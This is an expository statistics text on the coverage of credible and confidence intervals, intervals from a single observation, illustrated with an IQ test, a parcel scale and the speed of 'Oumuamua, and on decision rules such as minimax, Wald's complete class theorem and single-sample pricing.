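For the intelligence test, the table shows the coverage of the 95% credible interval and the mean squared error of the posterior mean after one reading. The figures are the same for true scores equally far below 100. In every row, the confidence interval's coverage is 95% and the raw reading's mean squared error is 100.

| True score | Distance from the prior mean, in prior standard deviations | Mean squared error of the posterior mean | Coverage of the credible interval |
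|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 48 | 98% |
| 115 | 1 | 69 | 95% |
| 130 | 2 | 133 | 85% |
| 145 | 3 | 240 | 64% |
| 160 | 4 | 389 | 38% |

Coverage falls as the true score moves away from the prior mean, because the centre of the interval moves less than the true score does and the width stays the same. For someone with a true score of 145, the posterior mean averages 131.2, and the interval extends only 16.3 points either side. It contains 145 only when the observed score is at least 141.4, which happens 64% of the time. With a hundred readings, coverage at 145 would be 94.6%.

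Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, finds the same pattern for one normal observation whose error variance equals the prior variance. Coverage exceeds 95% near the prior mean and approaches zero far from it. He warns that coverage may be worst for the people and places that matter most, such as students with low ability or counties with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas. Heinrich and colleagues note that in some problems a 95% credible interval has zero coverage at certain parameter values.

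A statistician can use a prior without giving up coverage. For one normal observation with known variance, John Pratt derived in 1963 the interval that has the smallest expected width under a given prior while still covering every true score exactly 95% of the time. Coverage requires that, at each true score, the readings that lead to a miss have a total probability of 5%, but they can be any readings. The usual confidence interval divides the 5% equally between readings that are too high and readings that are too low. Yu and Hoff (2016), in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, describe Pratt's method as a choice of where to allocate this error. For a true score far above 100, Pratt puts nearly all of it on readings that are too low. The prior makes those readings more likely than ones that are too high, so excluding the score from the interval when they occur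 shortens the interval more often.

If the person scores exactly 100, Pratt's interval for the intelligence test runs from 83.5 to 116.5. It is 33 points wide, about the same as the credible interval, while the usual confidence interval is 39 points wide. For a score of 130, Pratt's interval runs from 106.6 to 146.4, slightly wider than the usual interval but closer to the prior mean. For a score of 160, it is 53 points wide. A misleading prior therefore widens Pratt's interval, which the psychologist can see, whereas it reduces the coverage of a credible interval without any visible sign. Yu and Hoff suggest that few people have adopted Pratt's method because the variance is usually unknown and somebody has to specify the prior.

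Pratt's intervals do not generally contain exactly 95% of the posterior probability. Heinrich and colleagues observe that, whatever the prior, no procedure can keep both its coverage and its posterior probability constant, except in a few special cases. One of these is the improper uniform prior for a normal mean.

### When the prior does not match the cases

The guarantee holds on average over the prior that the psychologist used. If that prior describes the people who actually take the test, about 95% of their intervals will contain their true scores. If it does not, the theorem guarantees this coverage only for an imaginary population that matches the prior.

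Suppose the psychologist sees only children whose teachers think they are exceptionally able, and that these children's true scores average 130 with a standard deviation of 15. Intervals based on the general population's prior would contain the true score for only 80% of them. With a prior suited to these children, the posterior mean for a score of 130 would be 130, with no shrinkage. The usual confidence interval would contain the true score for 95% of the children, even if the psychologist didn't know how they came to be tested, because its coverage is 95% at every true score.

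How much coverage an interval loses from a mistaken prior depends on the kind of mistake. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (Gustafson and Greenland, 2009) simulates 500,000 studies of whether an exposure causes a disease. Each study produces one normally distributed estimate with a known error variance. Most true effects are close to zero and a few are large. The table gives the results for several 95% intervals, with effects measured as log odds ratios.

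| Interval | Share of studies covered | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | 95.0% | 0.62 |
| Credible interval, prior equal to the true distribution of effects | 95.0% | 0.33 |
| Credible interval, normal prior with the correct variance | 94.8% | 0.44 |
| Credible interval, normal prior with double the variance | 96.5% | 0.51 |
| Credible interval, normal prior with half the variance | 92.1% | 0.36 |

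A normal prior has the wrong shape for these effects, but with the correct variance its credible intervals lose almost no coverage. A prior that is too wide makes the intervals longer than necessary without reducing coverage, while one that is too narrow shortens them and lowers coverage, which fell to 89.8% with the worst prior that Gustafson and Greenland tried. They regard the losses as modest, and point out that 17% of the confidence intervals that excluded every negligible effect did so when the true effect was negligible, compared with 0.6% of such credible intervals from the correct prior. However, the credible intervals missed more of the effects that were not negligible.

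Larger losses are possible when priors come from human judgement. Berger imagines a computer program that asks users for their priors and reports 90% credible intervals, only 70% of which contain the true value. He notes that people tend to state priors that are too concentrated unless they take considerable care. The error need not be extreme to produce this result. In the intelligence test, if a psychologist used a prior with a standard deviation of 8 when true scores had a standard deviation of 15, 90% intervals based on one reading would contain the true score 70% of the time. With a hundred readings per person, the same prior would give 89% coverage.

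Berger argues that even Bayesians should regard such a program as faulty. Rubin had taken a similar view in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (1984), which opposed the idea that a Bayesian should settle on one model beforehand and then simply apply Bayes' theorem. He wanted applied Bayesians to use frequency calculations as well, including ones that compare their stated probabilities with how often events happen. Weather forecasters can do this by counting how often it rained on the days to which they gave a 20% chance of rain. But no such check can make an interval reliable for every possible truth. In *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, Rubin calls accurate Bayesian coverage whatever the truth may be "essentially impossible in practice".

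The comparison also needs many cases whose true values eventually become known. A clinic that retests its patients for years could discover that its 95% intervals contain the true value for only 80% of them, and change its prior. A psychologist who tests one child once has no such record, so the justification for the 95% in that child's credible interval depends on the reasons for thinking that the prior describes children like this one.

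## Confidence intervals from one observation

A psychologist who distrusts every available prior can still report a confidence interval, because its coverage is the same for common and uncommon true scores. But to calculate this interval, the psychologist needs to know how far observed scores tend to stray from true ones. The psychologist had such a figure (10 points), and so did the clerk with the parcel (2 grams). One observation can give a confidence interval even when nobody knows this figure, although many statisticians have assumed otherwise. The resulting interval is usually very wide.

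### Student's interval needs two observations

If an observation X is normal with mean μ and a known standard deviation σ, the interval X ± 1.96σ has exactly 95% coverage, as it did for the clerk's single reading. A 95% interval based on a thousand observations would be narrower, but its coverage would be the same.

When σ is unknown, the standard method estimates it from the data. William Gosset published this method in 1908 under the name "Student". For n observations with average X̄, Student's interval is

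X̄ ± k S/√n, where S² = Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)²/(n − 1)

The multiplier k allows for the error in S. For 95% confidence it is 1.98 with a hundred observations, 4.3 with three and 12.7 with two. With one observation, X̄ is the observation itself, and the formula for S² becomes zero divided by zero.

The usual default Bayesian prior also fails with one observation. Gerard (2026), in *Constructing and extending n=1 Bayesian confidence intervals for location parameters*, notes that this improper prior, proportional to 1/σ, reproduces Student's intervals when there are at least two observations. But after a single observation x, the posterior density for μ is proportional to 1/|μ − x|. Its integral is infinite, so it assigns no probabilities and gives no interval.

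Rodríguez shows in *Confidence Intervals From One Observation* that a finite confidence interval is possible from a single observation. He describes as folklore the belief that one observation carries no information about variability and that a finite interval is therefore impossible even in principle.

### An interval built around a guess

Suppose the clerk has lost the manufacturer's test results. He still knows that the scale's errors are normally distributed and centred on zero, but not how large they tend to be. Before weighing the parcel, he writes down any number *a*, such as the 100 grams stated on the label.

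The interval between a and the reading has 50% coverage. If a is below the true weight, the interval contains the true weight whenever the reading is too high, which happens half the time. The same reasoning works if a is above the true weight. The coverage is 50% for every σ because the argument uses only the symmetry of the errors. To get more coverage, the clerk has to widen the interval.

Rodríguez does this with the interval X ± t|X − a|, where t is greater than 1. The distance between the reading and the guess takes the place of the missing standard deviation. The interval fails to contain μ when

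|X − μ| > t|X − a|

which means that the reading is more than t times as far from μ as it is from a. Let D be the distance between μ and a. Solving the inequality shows that the interval misses only if the reading lies on the same side of μ as a, at a distance between Dt/(t + 1) and Dt/(t − 1). With t = 5, that is between 0.83D and 1.25D. The reading has to land close to a.

The clerk doesn't know D or σ, so he cannot calculate the probability of this, but he can find its largest possible value. If d = D/σ is the distance from μ to a in standard deviations, the probability of a miss is

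Φ(dt/(t − 1)) − Φ(dt/(t + 1))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. When d is small, the two limits are close together and few readings fall between them. When d is large, both limits are far out in the tail, where readings are rare. For t = 5 the probability peaks at d = 0.97, where it is 9.7%. The interval X ± 5|X − a| therefore has at least 90% coverage for every μ, every σ and every a. The table shows how its coverage and average width depend on the quality of the guess.

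| Distance from a to μ, in standard deviations | Coverage | Average width, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 9 |
| 1 | 90% | 12 |
| 2 | 96% | 20 |
| 3 | 99% | 30 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 100 |

When σ is known, a 90% interval is 3.3 standard deviations wide. The clerk's interval is more than twice as wide on average, even if his guess is perfect. With a = 100 and a reading of 103, the interval is 103 ± 15, or 88 to 118 grams. If he had written down zero instead, the interval would have run from −412 to 618 grams.

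Raising the confidence level makes the interval much wider. For large t, the miss probability is close to 2dφ(d)/t, where φ is the standard normal density. The product dφ(d) is largest at d = 1, where it equals 0.242, so the worst-case miss probability is about 0.484/t. A 95% interval therefore needs t = 9.68, and a 99% interval needs about 48, five times as much. If σ were known, going from 95% to 99% would widen the interval by only 31%. Wang and Ramdas (2024) prove in *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* that, at n = 1, any method that works for every normal distribution with miss probability at most δ has a worst-case width, in standard deviations, that grows at least in proportion to 1/δ. With more observations, the rate slows to δ^(−1/n).

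### Robbins's version for other distributions

The statistician Herbert Robbins found that the errors need not be normal. According to Rodríguez, who learned of the subject from him, X ± t|X − a| has coverage of at least

1 − 1/(1 + t)

for any distribution that is symmetric around μ and has a single peak there. At t = 9 that is 90%, and at t = 19 it is 95%.

A miss still requires the reading to fall between Dt/(t + 1) and Dt/(t − 1) from μ, on the side where a lies. This range makes up the outer 2/(t + 1) of the stretch from μ to the farther limit. Since the density never rises as one moves away from μ, the range contains at most 2/(t + 1) of the probability in that stretch. The stretch lies entirely on one side of μ, so it contains at most half of the total probability. The probability of a miss is therefore at most half of 2/(t + 1), which is 1/(t + 1).

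For the parcel, the 95% interval grows from 103 ± 29 grams if the errors are normal to 103 ± 57 grams if they can have any symmetric, single-peaked distribution. The wider interval's guarantee holds even when the errors have very heavy tails, as in the Cauchy distribution, where the average of a million observations locates the centre no better than a single observation does.

Rodríguez proposes a bet to anyone who doubts this. In each round, the opponent chooses a permitted distribution and its centre however they like, and a computer draws one number x from it. Rodríguez wins $1 if x ± 9|x| contains the centre and loses $5 if it does not. He would gain at least 40 cents a round on average, and he suggests playing a couple of hundred rounds. Each round uses only one observation, but his confidence about the total comes from the number of rounds.

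The result requires a symmetric distribution. The contract discussed earlier, which pays £1 million with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, has a mean of £10,000. With a = £5 and t = 19, a payment of zero gives an interval from −£95 to £95. This happens 99% of the time, and the interval misses the mean, so the coverage is only 1%. A single observation cannot show whether the distribution is symmetric, so the assumption must be justified by other information.

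### Limits for the standard deviation

One reading cannot provide an ordinary estimate of σ, but it can rule out very large values. If σ were enormous, the reading would be unlikely to land close to any number a chosen in advance. With normal errors, Rodríguez's 95% interval for σ runs from zero to 17|X − a|. It misses σ only when the reading falls within σ/17 of a. This is most likely when a equals μ, where the density is highest, and even then the probability is only 4.7%. For the parcel, the upper limit is 17 × 3 = 51 grams, while the true σ is 2 grams.

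Without further knowledge, the clerk cannot set a positive lower limit on σ, since the parcel might weigh exactly 103 grams and the scale might be perfect. Rodríguez shows that a lower limit is possible if the user can say that a is within some number of standard deviations of μ. If the label is within 3.3σ of the true weight, for example, the clerk can state with 95% confidence that σ is between 0.6 and 51 grams.

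He argues that people often have such knowledge and gives his own desk as an example. Before measuring it with a ruler marked in centimetres, he knew that it was between 1 and 3 metres long and that the ruler's errors could not be smaller than a certain size. From these facts he derives an interval of about 99% confidence for σ, the standard deviation of the ruler's error, from |x − 2|/1,500 to 70|x − 2| metres. If the desk measured 2.1 metres, the interval would run from 0.07 millimetres to 7 metres. This interval is valid, but anyone who has used a ruler could estimate σ better without it.

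### Who found it, and whether it can be improved

It is unclear who first thought of a confidence interval from one observation. Rodríguez, repeating what Robbins told him, credits an electrical engineer named Robert Machol with discovering it in 1964. Machol and Rosenblatt (1966) published a two-page note on the subject, *Confidence interval based on single observation*. Portnoy and DasGupta (2022), in *Valid confidence intervals for μ,σ when there is only one observation available*, trace the first published version to a 1962 paper by Abbott and Rosenblatt, which used the interval X ± c|X|. Charles Stein taught a different version, from −c|X| to c|X|, in a course at Stanford in 1965. Stephen Portnoy, a student in the course, recorded in his notes that Stein introduced it as "an amusing problem". Because several people attribute the idea to Robbins, Portnoy and DasGupta suspect that theoretical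 statisticians knew of it before 1960.

In *Invariance, Optimality, and a 1-Observation Confidence Interval for a Normal Mean*, Portnoy (2019) asked which interval was best, a question Stein had not addressed half a century earlier. He looked for the minimax rule, the one whose greatest expected length is smallest among all procedures with the same coverage. This rule chooses randomly between two intervals of the form c₁X to c₂X, and it is uniformly better than both Stein's interval and X ± c|X|. Portnoy (2017) gives the proof in the companion paper, *Some Theorems on Optimality of a Single Observation Confidence Interval*, and reports from numerical work that a single interval, with no random choice, appears to be optimal when coverage is above about 80%.

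At 95% coverage, the best interval of this form is only 0.3% narrower than Stein's and Abbott and Rosenblatt's. It runs from −9.15X to 10.15X when X is positive, a width of 19.30|X|, while the other two are both 19.36|X| wide. These intervals are therefore wide because one observation provides so little information, and a better design can barely narrow them. Portnoy and DasGupta call the results for a single number "mainly an intriguing curiosity".

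### A prior that gives the same interval

In most papers the interval appears fully formed, followed by a proof that it works. Gerard wanted to derive it from general principles, and found a prior that produces almost exactly the best interval. With a general guess a, and an observation x above it, that interval runs from

a − 9.15(x − a) to a + 10.15(x − a)

Gerard's prior sets σ equal to |μ − a| and gives μ an improper density proportional to 1/|μ − a|. With β = μ − a and y = x − a, the likelihood is φ(y/β − 1)/|β|, and multiplying it by the prior gives a posterior density for β proportional to φ(y/β − 1)/β². Changing the variable from β to 1/β removes the factor 1/β², so the posterior distribution of 1/β is normal with mean 1/y and standard deviation 1/|y|.

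When μ is very far from a, 1/β is very close to zero, and zero is exactly one standard deviation from the mean of this normal distribution. The posterior probability that β exceeds a large number z is therefore about φ(1)|y|/z, or 0.242|y|/z. The same factor of 0.242 determines the confidence interval's worst-case miss probability, which also occurs when a is about one standard deviation from μ. In effect, the prior assumes this worst case.

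For 95% intervals, the Bayesian and frequentist limits agree to two decimal places, and the credible interval's coverage is never more than one in a million below 95%. The match is worse at low confidence levels. For example, the 70% credible interval's coverage falls to 68.3% in the worst case. For Cauchy errors, the corresponding prior gives exact agreement at every level from 50% upwards.

This prior is hard to imagine as anyone's honest opinion, because nobody has reason to think that a scale's standard deviation exactly equals the error in the label. The posterior is just as strange, because it always puts half its probability between the guess and the observation, however close together they are. Gerard chose the prior for how thick it makes the posterior's tails. He could do this because one observation carries no information about the ratio of |μ − a| to σ. A second observation does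 carry some, and the method then fails. In his simulations with 2, 10 and 100 observations, the credible intervals had the right coverage only when σ equaled |μ − a|.

### The speed of an interstellar object

In October 2017 astronomers discovered 'Oumuamua, the first known object to enter the Solar System from interstellar space. Its speed relative to the Sun, before the Sun's gravity accelerated it, was 26.4 kilometres per second. For almost two years it was the only such object known. Gerard uses it to ask what we can learn from one speed about μ, the mean speed of all interstellar objects, if their speeds follow a normal distribution.

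Eight months before the discovery, Engelhardt and colleagues had predicted that these speeds would resemble those of nearby stars, with a mean of 25 km/s and a standard deviation of 5 km/s. Gerard therefore sets his guess, a, to 25 km/s. The observation is 1.4 km/s above the guess, so the 95% credible interval runs from 25 − 9.15 × 1.4 to 25 + 10.15 × 1.4, or 12.2 to 39.2 km/s. His table gives the same endpoints for the corresponding frequentist confidence interval.

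The result depends heavily on a, as the table shows for five possible guesses.

| Guess a (km/s) | 95% interval for the mean speed (km/s) | Width (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −242 to 268 | 510 |
| 20 | −39 to 85 | 124 |
| 25 | 12 to 39 | 27 |
| 26 | 22 to 30 | 8 |
| 30 | −7 to 63 | 69 |

Each of these procedures has at least 95% coverage if the user fixes *a* before seeing the observation. An astronomer who chose *a* afterwards could set it to 26.4 and report an interval of zero width. An astronomer who guessed zero would learn almost nothing, since a speed cannot be negative and nobody expected the average to exceed 268 km/s.

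Even the interval for a = 25 is narrow partly by luck. If Engelhardt and colleagues were exactly right about both the mean and the standard deviation, the interval would be 77 km/s wide on average. It is 27 km/s wide because 'Oumuamua's speed happened to be within 1.4 km/s of the guess, which would happen only 22% of the time. An astronomer willing to trust the predicted standard deviation of 5 km/s could use the ordinary interval, 26.4 ± 9.8 km/s, which is always 20 km/s wide. The narrow interval for a = 26 deserves particular caution, because this kind of interval misses μ only when the observation is much closer to a than to μ, which is also when the interval is short.

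Rodríguez shows that the expected length of the interval is smallest when a equals μ, so the user should set a to the best available prior guess of μ. He remarks that this looks like "Bayesianism sneaking in". Blachman and Machol (1987), in *Confidence intervals based on one or more observations*, call the role of a "reminiscent of but quite different from" that of a prior. The main difference is that a bad guess widens the confidence interval without reducing its coverage, whereas a credible interval loses coverage. Pratt's interval also widens without losing coverage, but his method requires a known σ.

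### Adding a second and third object

Gerard's other derivation treats the guess as if it were a second observation. The average of x and a is (x + a)/2, and their sample standard deviation is |x − a|/√2, so Student's formula can be applied to the pair. The multiplier has to be larger than for two genuine observations, because a is not a real draw from the distribution. The 95% interval extends 9.65 times the distance between x and a on either side of their average, compared with 6.35 times the distance for two genuine observations.

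Unlike the credible interval, this method still works with more data. The user adds the guess to the sample as one extra value and uses a multiplier that guarantees coverage for every μ and σ. Astronomers have since found two more interstellar objects, Borisov in 2019 at 32.3 km/s and ATLAS in 2025 at 58.0 km/s. The table compares the 95% intervals for the mean speed, in km/s. The third column uses Yu and Hoff's method, which extends Pratt's to allow for an unknown variance.

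| Objects observed | With the guess a = 25 added | Yu and Hoff | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 to 39.2 | none | none |
| 2 | 14.9 to 40.9 | 9.9 to 48.1 | −8.1 to 66.8 |
| 3 | 6.6 to 64.3 | 9.9 to 67.2 | −2.8 to 80.6 |

With two observations, adding the guess shortens the interval on average if a is within about 4.5 standard deviations of μ. With ten, it makes little difference. Here the third object, ATLAS, was so much faster than the other two that it more than doubled the width of the interval that includes the guess. Gerard calculates that a speed as extreme as that of ATLAS had a probability of only 2.5%, judging from 'Oumuamua alone. He suggests that ATLAS may come from a different population of stars, or that the speeds are not normally distributed. If the speeds are not normally distributed, the 95% guarantee for the interval from 'Oumuamua does not hold as stated, and nobody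 could have detected this from one speed.

### Intervals from e-values

Wang and Ramdas use e-values to construct a one-observation interval. An e-value is a non-negative quantity, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if a given hypothesis is true. Large e-values count as evidence against the hypothesis. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an e-value reaches 1/δ is at most δ when the hypothesis is true. A confidence interval can therefore consist of all values of μ whose e-values are below 1/δ.

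For one normal observation with unknown σ, they use

|X − μ| exp((1 − X²)/2)

The difficulty is to show that its expected value is at most 1 for every σ. They do this by showing that it never exceeds the standard normal density at X divided by the normal density with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected value of that ratio is exactly 1 when μ and σ are the true values, whatever they are. Setting the e-value equal to 1/δ and solving for μ gives the interval

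X ± (1/δ) exp((X² − 1)/2)

This formula needs no numerical search, and its proof takes two lines. The approach also extends to data that arrive one at a time, giving intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the data and whenever the researcher stops collecting them. Wang and Ramdas say that the older intervals are often narrower at n = 1. At 95% confidence they always are, because the new interval's margin is at least 20|X|, compared with 9.68|X| for Abbott and Rosenblatt's interval. The bound of 20|X| holds because exp((X² − 1)/2) is never less than |X|.

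The user has to choose a unit of measurement as well as a guess. For 'Oumuamua, a guess of 25 km/s and a unit of 5 km/s give an interval of 26.4 ± 63 km/s. The best unit would have been 1.4 km/s, which gives a margin of 28 km/s. Multiplying the margin by a random number between 0 and 1 would halve the average width without reducing coverage below 95%, but two astronomers with the same observation would then report different intervals.

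Wang and Ramdas point out that all these intervals, including their own before randomization, contain zero, or whatever other constant the user chose as the guess a, regardless of the observation. The intervals are constructed so that the margin is always larger than the distance from the observation to a, so no single observation, however far from a, can count against the guess.

A single observation can count against values of the mean other than a. Suppose a doctor predicts that a drug will lower blood pressure by 10 points on average, and the first patient's falls by 10.5. If patients' responses are normally distributed, the 95% interval with a set to the predicted 10 runs from 5.7 to 15.3 points, which excludes zero. The doctor has no estimate of how much patients vary, but if the drug had no average effect, a result so close to the prediction would be unlikely however much they varied.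 If the doctor had set a = 0, no result from one patient could have excluded zero.

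## Comparing decision rules when there is one observation

Suppose a doctor gives a new drug to one patient, who recovers, and must then give a single estimate of the drug's recovery rate, p. The maximum likelihood estimate is 1, because p = 1 makes the observed recovery most probable. Laplace's rule of succession gives 2/3, and the minimax rule for squared error gives 3/4. With plenty of data, the choice of rule would hardly matter. If 60 of 100 patients recovered, the estimates would be 0.600, 0.598 and 0.591. With one patient, the estimates differ widely, so the doctor has to compare the rules by their risks at n = 1.

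### Three estimates from one patient

Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule estimates a success rate as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. This is the posterior mean under a uniform prior. After one patient recovers, the posterior density for the recovery rate p is 2p, and its mean is 2/3. If the patient had not recovered, the estimate would have been 1/3.

With one patient, an estimator is just a pair of numbers, one to report after a recovery and one to report otherwise. Maximum likelihood reports 1 or 0, and the minimax rule reports 3/4 or 1/4. The patient recovers with probability p, in which case maximum likelihood is too high by 1 − p. Otherwise it is too low by p. Its risk is therefore

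p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The same calculation gives an expected squared error of (1 − 3p + 3p²)/9 for Laplace's rule and a constant 1/16 for the minimax rule. The table also includes a doctor who ignores the observed patient and always estimates 1/2.

| Rule | Risk at p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | Worst risk | Average over all p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | 0.090 | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
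| Laplace | 0.111 | 0.081 | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| Minimax | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Always 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Maximum likelihood has the lowest risk only if the drug cures fewer than 6.7% of patients or more than 93.3%. For any rate between about 15% and 85%, a doctor who used it would do worse than one who ignored the patient's result. Laplace's rule has a lower risk than the minimax rule for rates between 18% and 82%. It also necessarily has the lowest average risk in the last column, because that column weights all rates equally, as Laplace's prior does.

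The minimax rule is a posterior mean too. Lecture notes from Duke University derive it from the family of Beta(a, b) priors, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). After X successes in n trials, the posterior mean is (a + X)/(a + b + n), so the prior has the same effect as a + b earlier patients of whom a recovered. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). When a = b, the risk simplifies to

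[a² + (n − 4a²)p(1 − p)] / (n + 2a)²

and p drops out if a = √n/2. At n = 1 this is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, which gives an estimate of 3/4 after a recovery and a constant risk of 1/16.

A posterior mean with constant risk is always minimax. Under the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, no rule has an average risk below 1/16, and a rule's worst risk is at least its average, so no rule has a worst risk below 1/16. UW-Madison's *Stat 710 Lecture 3* (2019) adds that if the Bayes rule is unique, as it is here, no other rule is minimax.

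This prior need not describe anyone's opinion of the drug. The minimax rule's prior changes with the number of patients, and is Beta(5, 5) for 100, but a doctor's opinion should not depend on how many patients the trial will enrol. The rule's advantage over maximum likelihood shrinks as the number of patients grows. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 11* gives the rule's constant risk as n/(4(n + √n)²). With 10,000 patients, this is lower than the risk of maximum likelihood only for recovery rates between 43% and 57%, and by at most 2%. With one patient, it is lower for rates between 6.7% and 93.3%, and is a quarter of maximum likelihood's worst risk.

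The minimax rule also depends on the loss function. Suppose the doctor divides the squared error by p(1 − p), because an error of five percentage points matters more for a very rare outcome than for a common one. Maximum likelihood then has a constant risk of 1 and becomes the minimax rule, while the risk of the 3/4 rule grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. With a uniform prior, the Bayes estimate after a recovery is now also 1, because any lower estimate has an infinite posterior expected loss.

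### When unbiasedness gives impossible answers

Some frequentists narrow the choice by accepting only unbiased estimators. With one patient, the maximum likelihood estimator is the only unbiased one. If the doctor reports d₁ after a recovery and d₀ otherwise, the average report is pd₁ + (1 − p)d₀, which equals p for every p only if d₁ = 1 and d₀ = 0.

In other problems, the only unbiased estimator gives absurd answers. Suppose a mountain rescue station received X calls last night, and its manager wants to estimate the chance that the next two nights will bring none. If the nightly number of calls follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the probability of x calls is e^(−λ)λ^x/x!, and the chance of two quiet nights is e^(−2λ). An estimator δ(X) is unbiased if

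Σ δ(x) e^(−λ)λ^x/x! = e^(−2λ)

for every λ. Multiplying both sides by e^λ leaves Σ δ(x)λ^x/x! on the left and e^(−λ) on the right. The power series of e^(−λ) is Σ (−1)^x λ^x/x!, and two power series that agree for every λ have the same coefficients. So δ(x) must be (−1)^x.

The manager would report that two quiet nights are certain after four calls, and that they have a probability of −1 after three. If the station averages three calls a night, the true chance is 0.25%. The estimator is unbiased because even counts are 0.25 percentage points more likely than odd ones, so the errors cancel over many repetitions. But no single report is close to the truth, and the mean squared error is almost 1. The maximum likelihood estimate, e^(−2X), averages 7.5%, so it is considerably biased, but its mean squared error is only 0.05.

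With n nights and a total of T calls, the unbiased estimator is (1 − 2/n)^T. For a hundred nights this is 0.98^T, which barely differs from the maximum likelihood estimate, so a manager with that much data would not notice a problem.

The manager can improve on (−1)^X by reporting 0 instead of −1. This reduces the error after every odd count, whatever λ is, and changes nothing after an even count. Statisticians call an estimator inadmissible if another rule has a risk at least as low at every parameter value and lower at some. Ruling out inadmissible estimators is a much weaker requirement than unbiasedness, and it doesn't require a prior.

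### Wald's complete class theorem

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald showed that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is either a Bayes rule, meaning one that minimizes average risk under some prior, or a limit of Bayes rules. The result holds for any sample size, including a single observation.

The simplest case has only two parameter values, as with the tea taster, who is either guessing or skilled. Represent each rule by a point on a graph, with its risk if she is guessing on the horizontal axis and its risk if she is skilled on the vertical axis. A judge who picks between two rules at random can reach any point on the line between them, so the points form a convex set. If a rule is admissible, no point in the set lies below it and to the left. A straight line can therefore touch the set at that rule's point, with the rest of the set on or above the line. The equation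 of the line has the form

π₁R₁ + π₂R₂ = constant

where R₁ and R₂ are the two risks, and π₁ and π₂ are non-negative weights that add up to 1. Every other rule has at least as high a value of π₁R₁ + π₂R₂. The weights act as a prior, and the rule is the Bayes rule for it. The number of cups she tasted never enters the argument.

The argument extends to any finite number of parameter values, provided the set of risks includes its own boundary. For an infinite range of values, it is still enough to consider Bayes rules if the range is closed and bounded and the risks vary continuously, as they do for a recovery rate between 0 and 1. When the parameter can be any number, the theorem must include limits of Bayes rules and requires conditions on the model and the loss. The clerk's rule "report the reading" is one of these limits, because widening a normal prior moves the posterior mean closer to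 the reading without reaching it. According to lecture notes from Stanford University (2015), no proper prior makes the average of normal data a Bayes estimator under squared error, although the average minimizes average risk under the improper uniform prior.

The theorem does not guarantee that every limit of Bayes rules is admissible. Charles Stein found that, for estimating three or more normal means together, another estimator has a lower total risk than the raw readings, whatever the means are.

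For one patient, among rules whose estimates lie between 0 and 1, the theorem eliminates only those that give a lower estimate after a recovery than after a failure. For example, reporting 1/4 after a recovery and 3/4 after a failure has a higher risk at every p than always reporting 1/2. All the other rules are admissible, including every rule in the table. Maximum likelihood is the Bayes rule for a doctor who is sure that the drug cures either everyone or no one.

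So admissibility doesn't determine whether to answer 1, 3/4 or 2/3, and each answer corresponds to a different prior. Someone can still choose the minimax rule for its worst-case risk without believing its prior. But at n = 1 these priors differ widely, and the doctor should check whether the chosen one is plausible, given that few drugs cure everyone or no one.

### Setting a price after seeing one buyer

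In some decisions, a person with one observation and no prior can guarantee a fixed share of the best possible result. Suppose a guitar maker learns the most that one customer would have paid for a guitar, and must name a take-it-or-leave-it price for the next customer. The two customers' valuations are independent draws from the same unknown distribution. An obvious rule is to charge the next customer what the previous one would have paid. Dhangwatnotai, Roughgarden and Yan (2014), in *Revenue Maximization with a Single Sample*, prove that for a broad class of distributions this rule earns, on average, at least half as much as the best price would.

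Their proof describes each price by q, the probability that a buyer accepts it. If v(q) is the price that a share q of buyers would accept, the expected revenue per buyer is

R(q) = q · v(q)

A distribution is regular if the curve R is concave, meaning that each further percentage point of buyers adds no more revenue than the one before. Let q* be the point where R is highest, so that the best attainable revenue is R(q*).

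A randomly sampled buyer is equally likely to have any rank among buyers, so the q of the sampled price is uniform between 0 and 1. The average revenue from posting the sampled price is therefore the average height of the curve, which equals the area under it. Because the curve is concave and never negative, the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (q*, R(q*)) lies beneath it. The triangle has base 1 and height R(q*), so the average revenue is at least half the best revenue.

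If valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, then v(q) = 1 − q and R(q) = q(1 − q). Brown University's *Posted-Price Mechanisms* (2023) plots this curve, which peaks at a revenue of 1/4 when the price is 1/2. The area under the curve is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, two thirds of that peak. If valuations were instead uniform between £0 and £1,200, a maker who knew this would charge £600 and expect £300 per customer. Using the sampled valuation as the price would bring in £200 per customer on average.

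The guarantee of one half also follows from an auction theorem that Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved in 1996. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidders have no reason to misstate their valuations. Bulow and Klemperer showed that, for regular distributions, such an auction with two bidders earns at least as much on average as offering the best price to one bidder. Each of the two bidders in effect faces a price equal to the other's valuation and contributes half of the expected revenue, so a price set at one observed valuation earns at least half as much on average as the best price. A seller can use this result in a real auction by picking one bidder at random and using that person's bid as the minimum price for the others.

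### Charging less than the sample

Half is the best guarantee a seller can get without randomizing. *Making the Most of Your Samples* (Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden, 2014) shows this with two distributions. In one, all buyers have the same valuation, so a rule that charges more than the sample would sell nothing. In the other, a share 1/(v + 1) of buyers would pay v or more. A price of v then earns v/(v + 1), which rises towards 1 as v increases. Charging the sample earns half of that limit on average, and charging less than the sample earns less. A seller who randomizes the price can guarantee slightly more than half.

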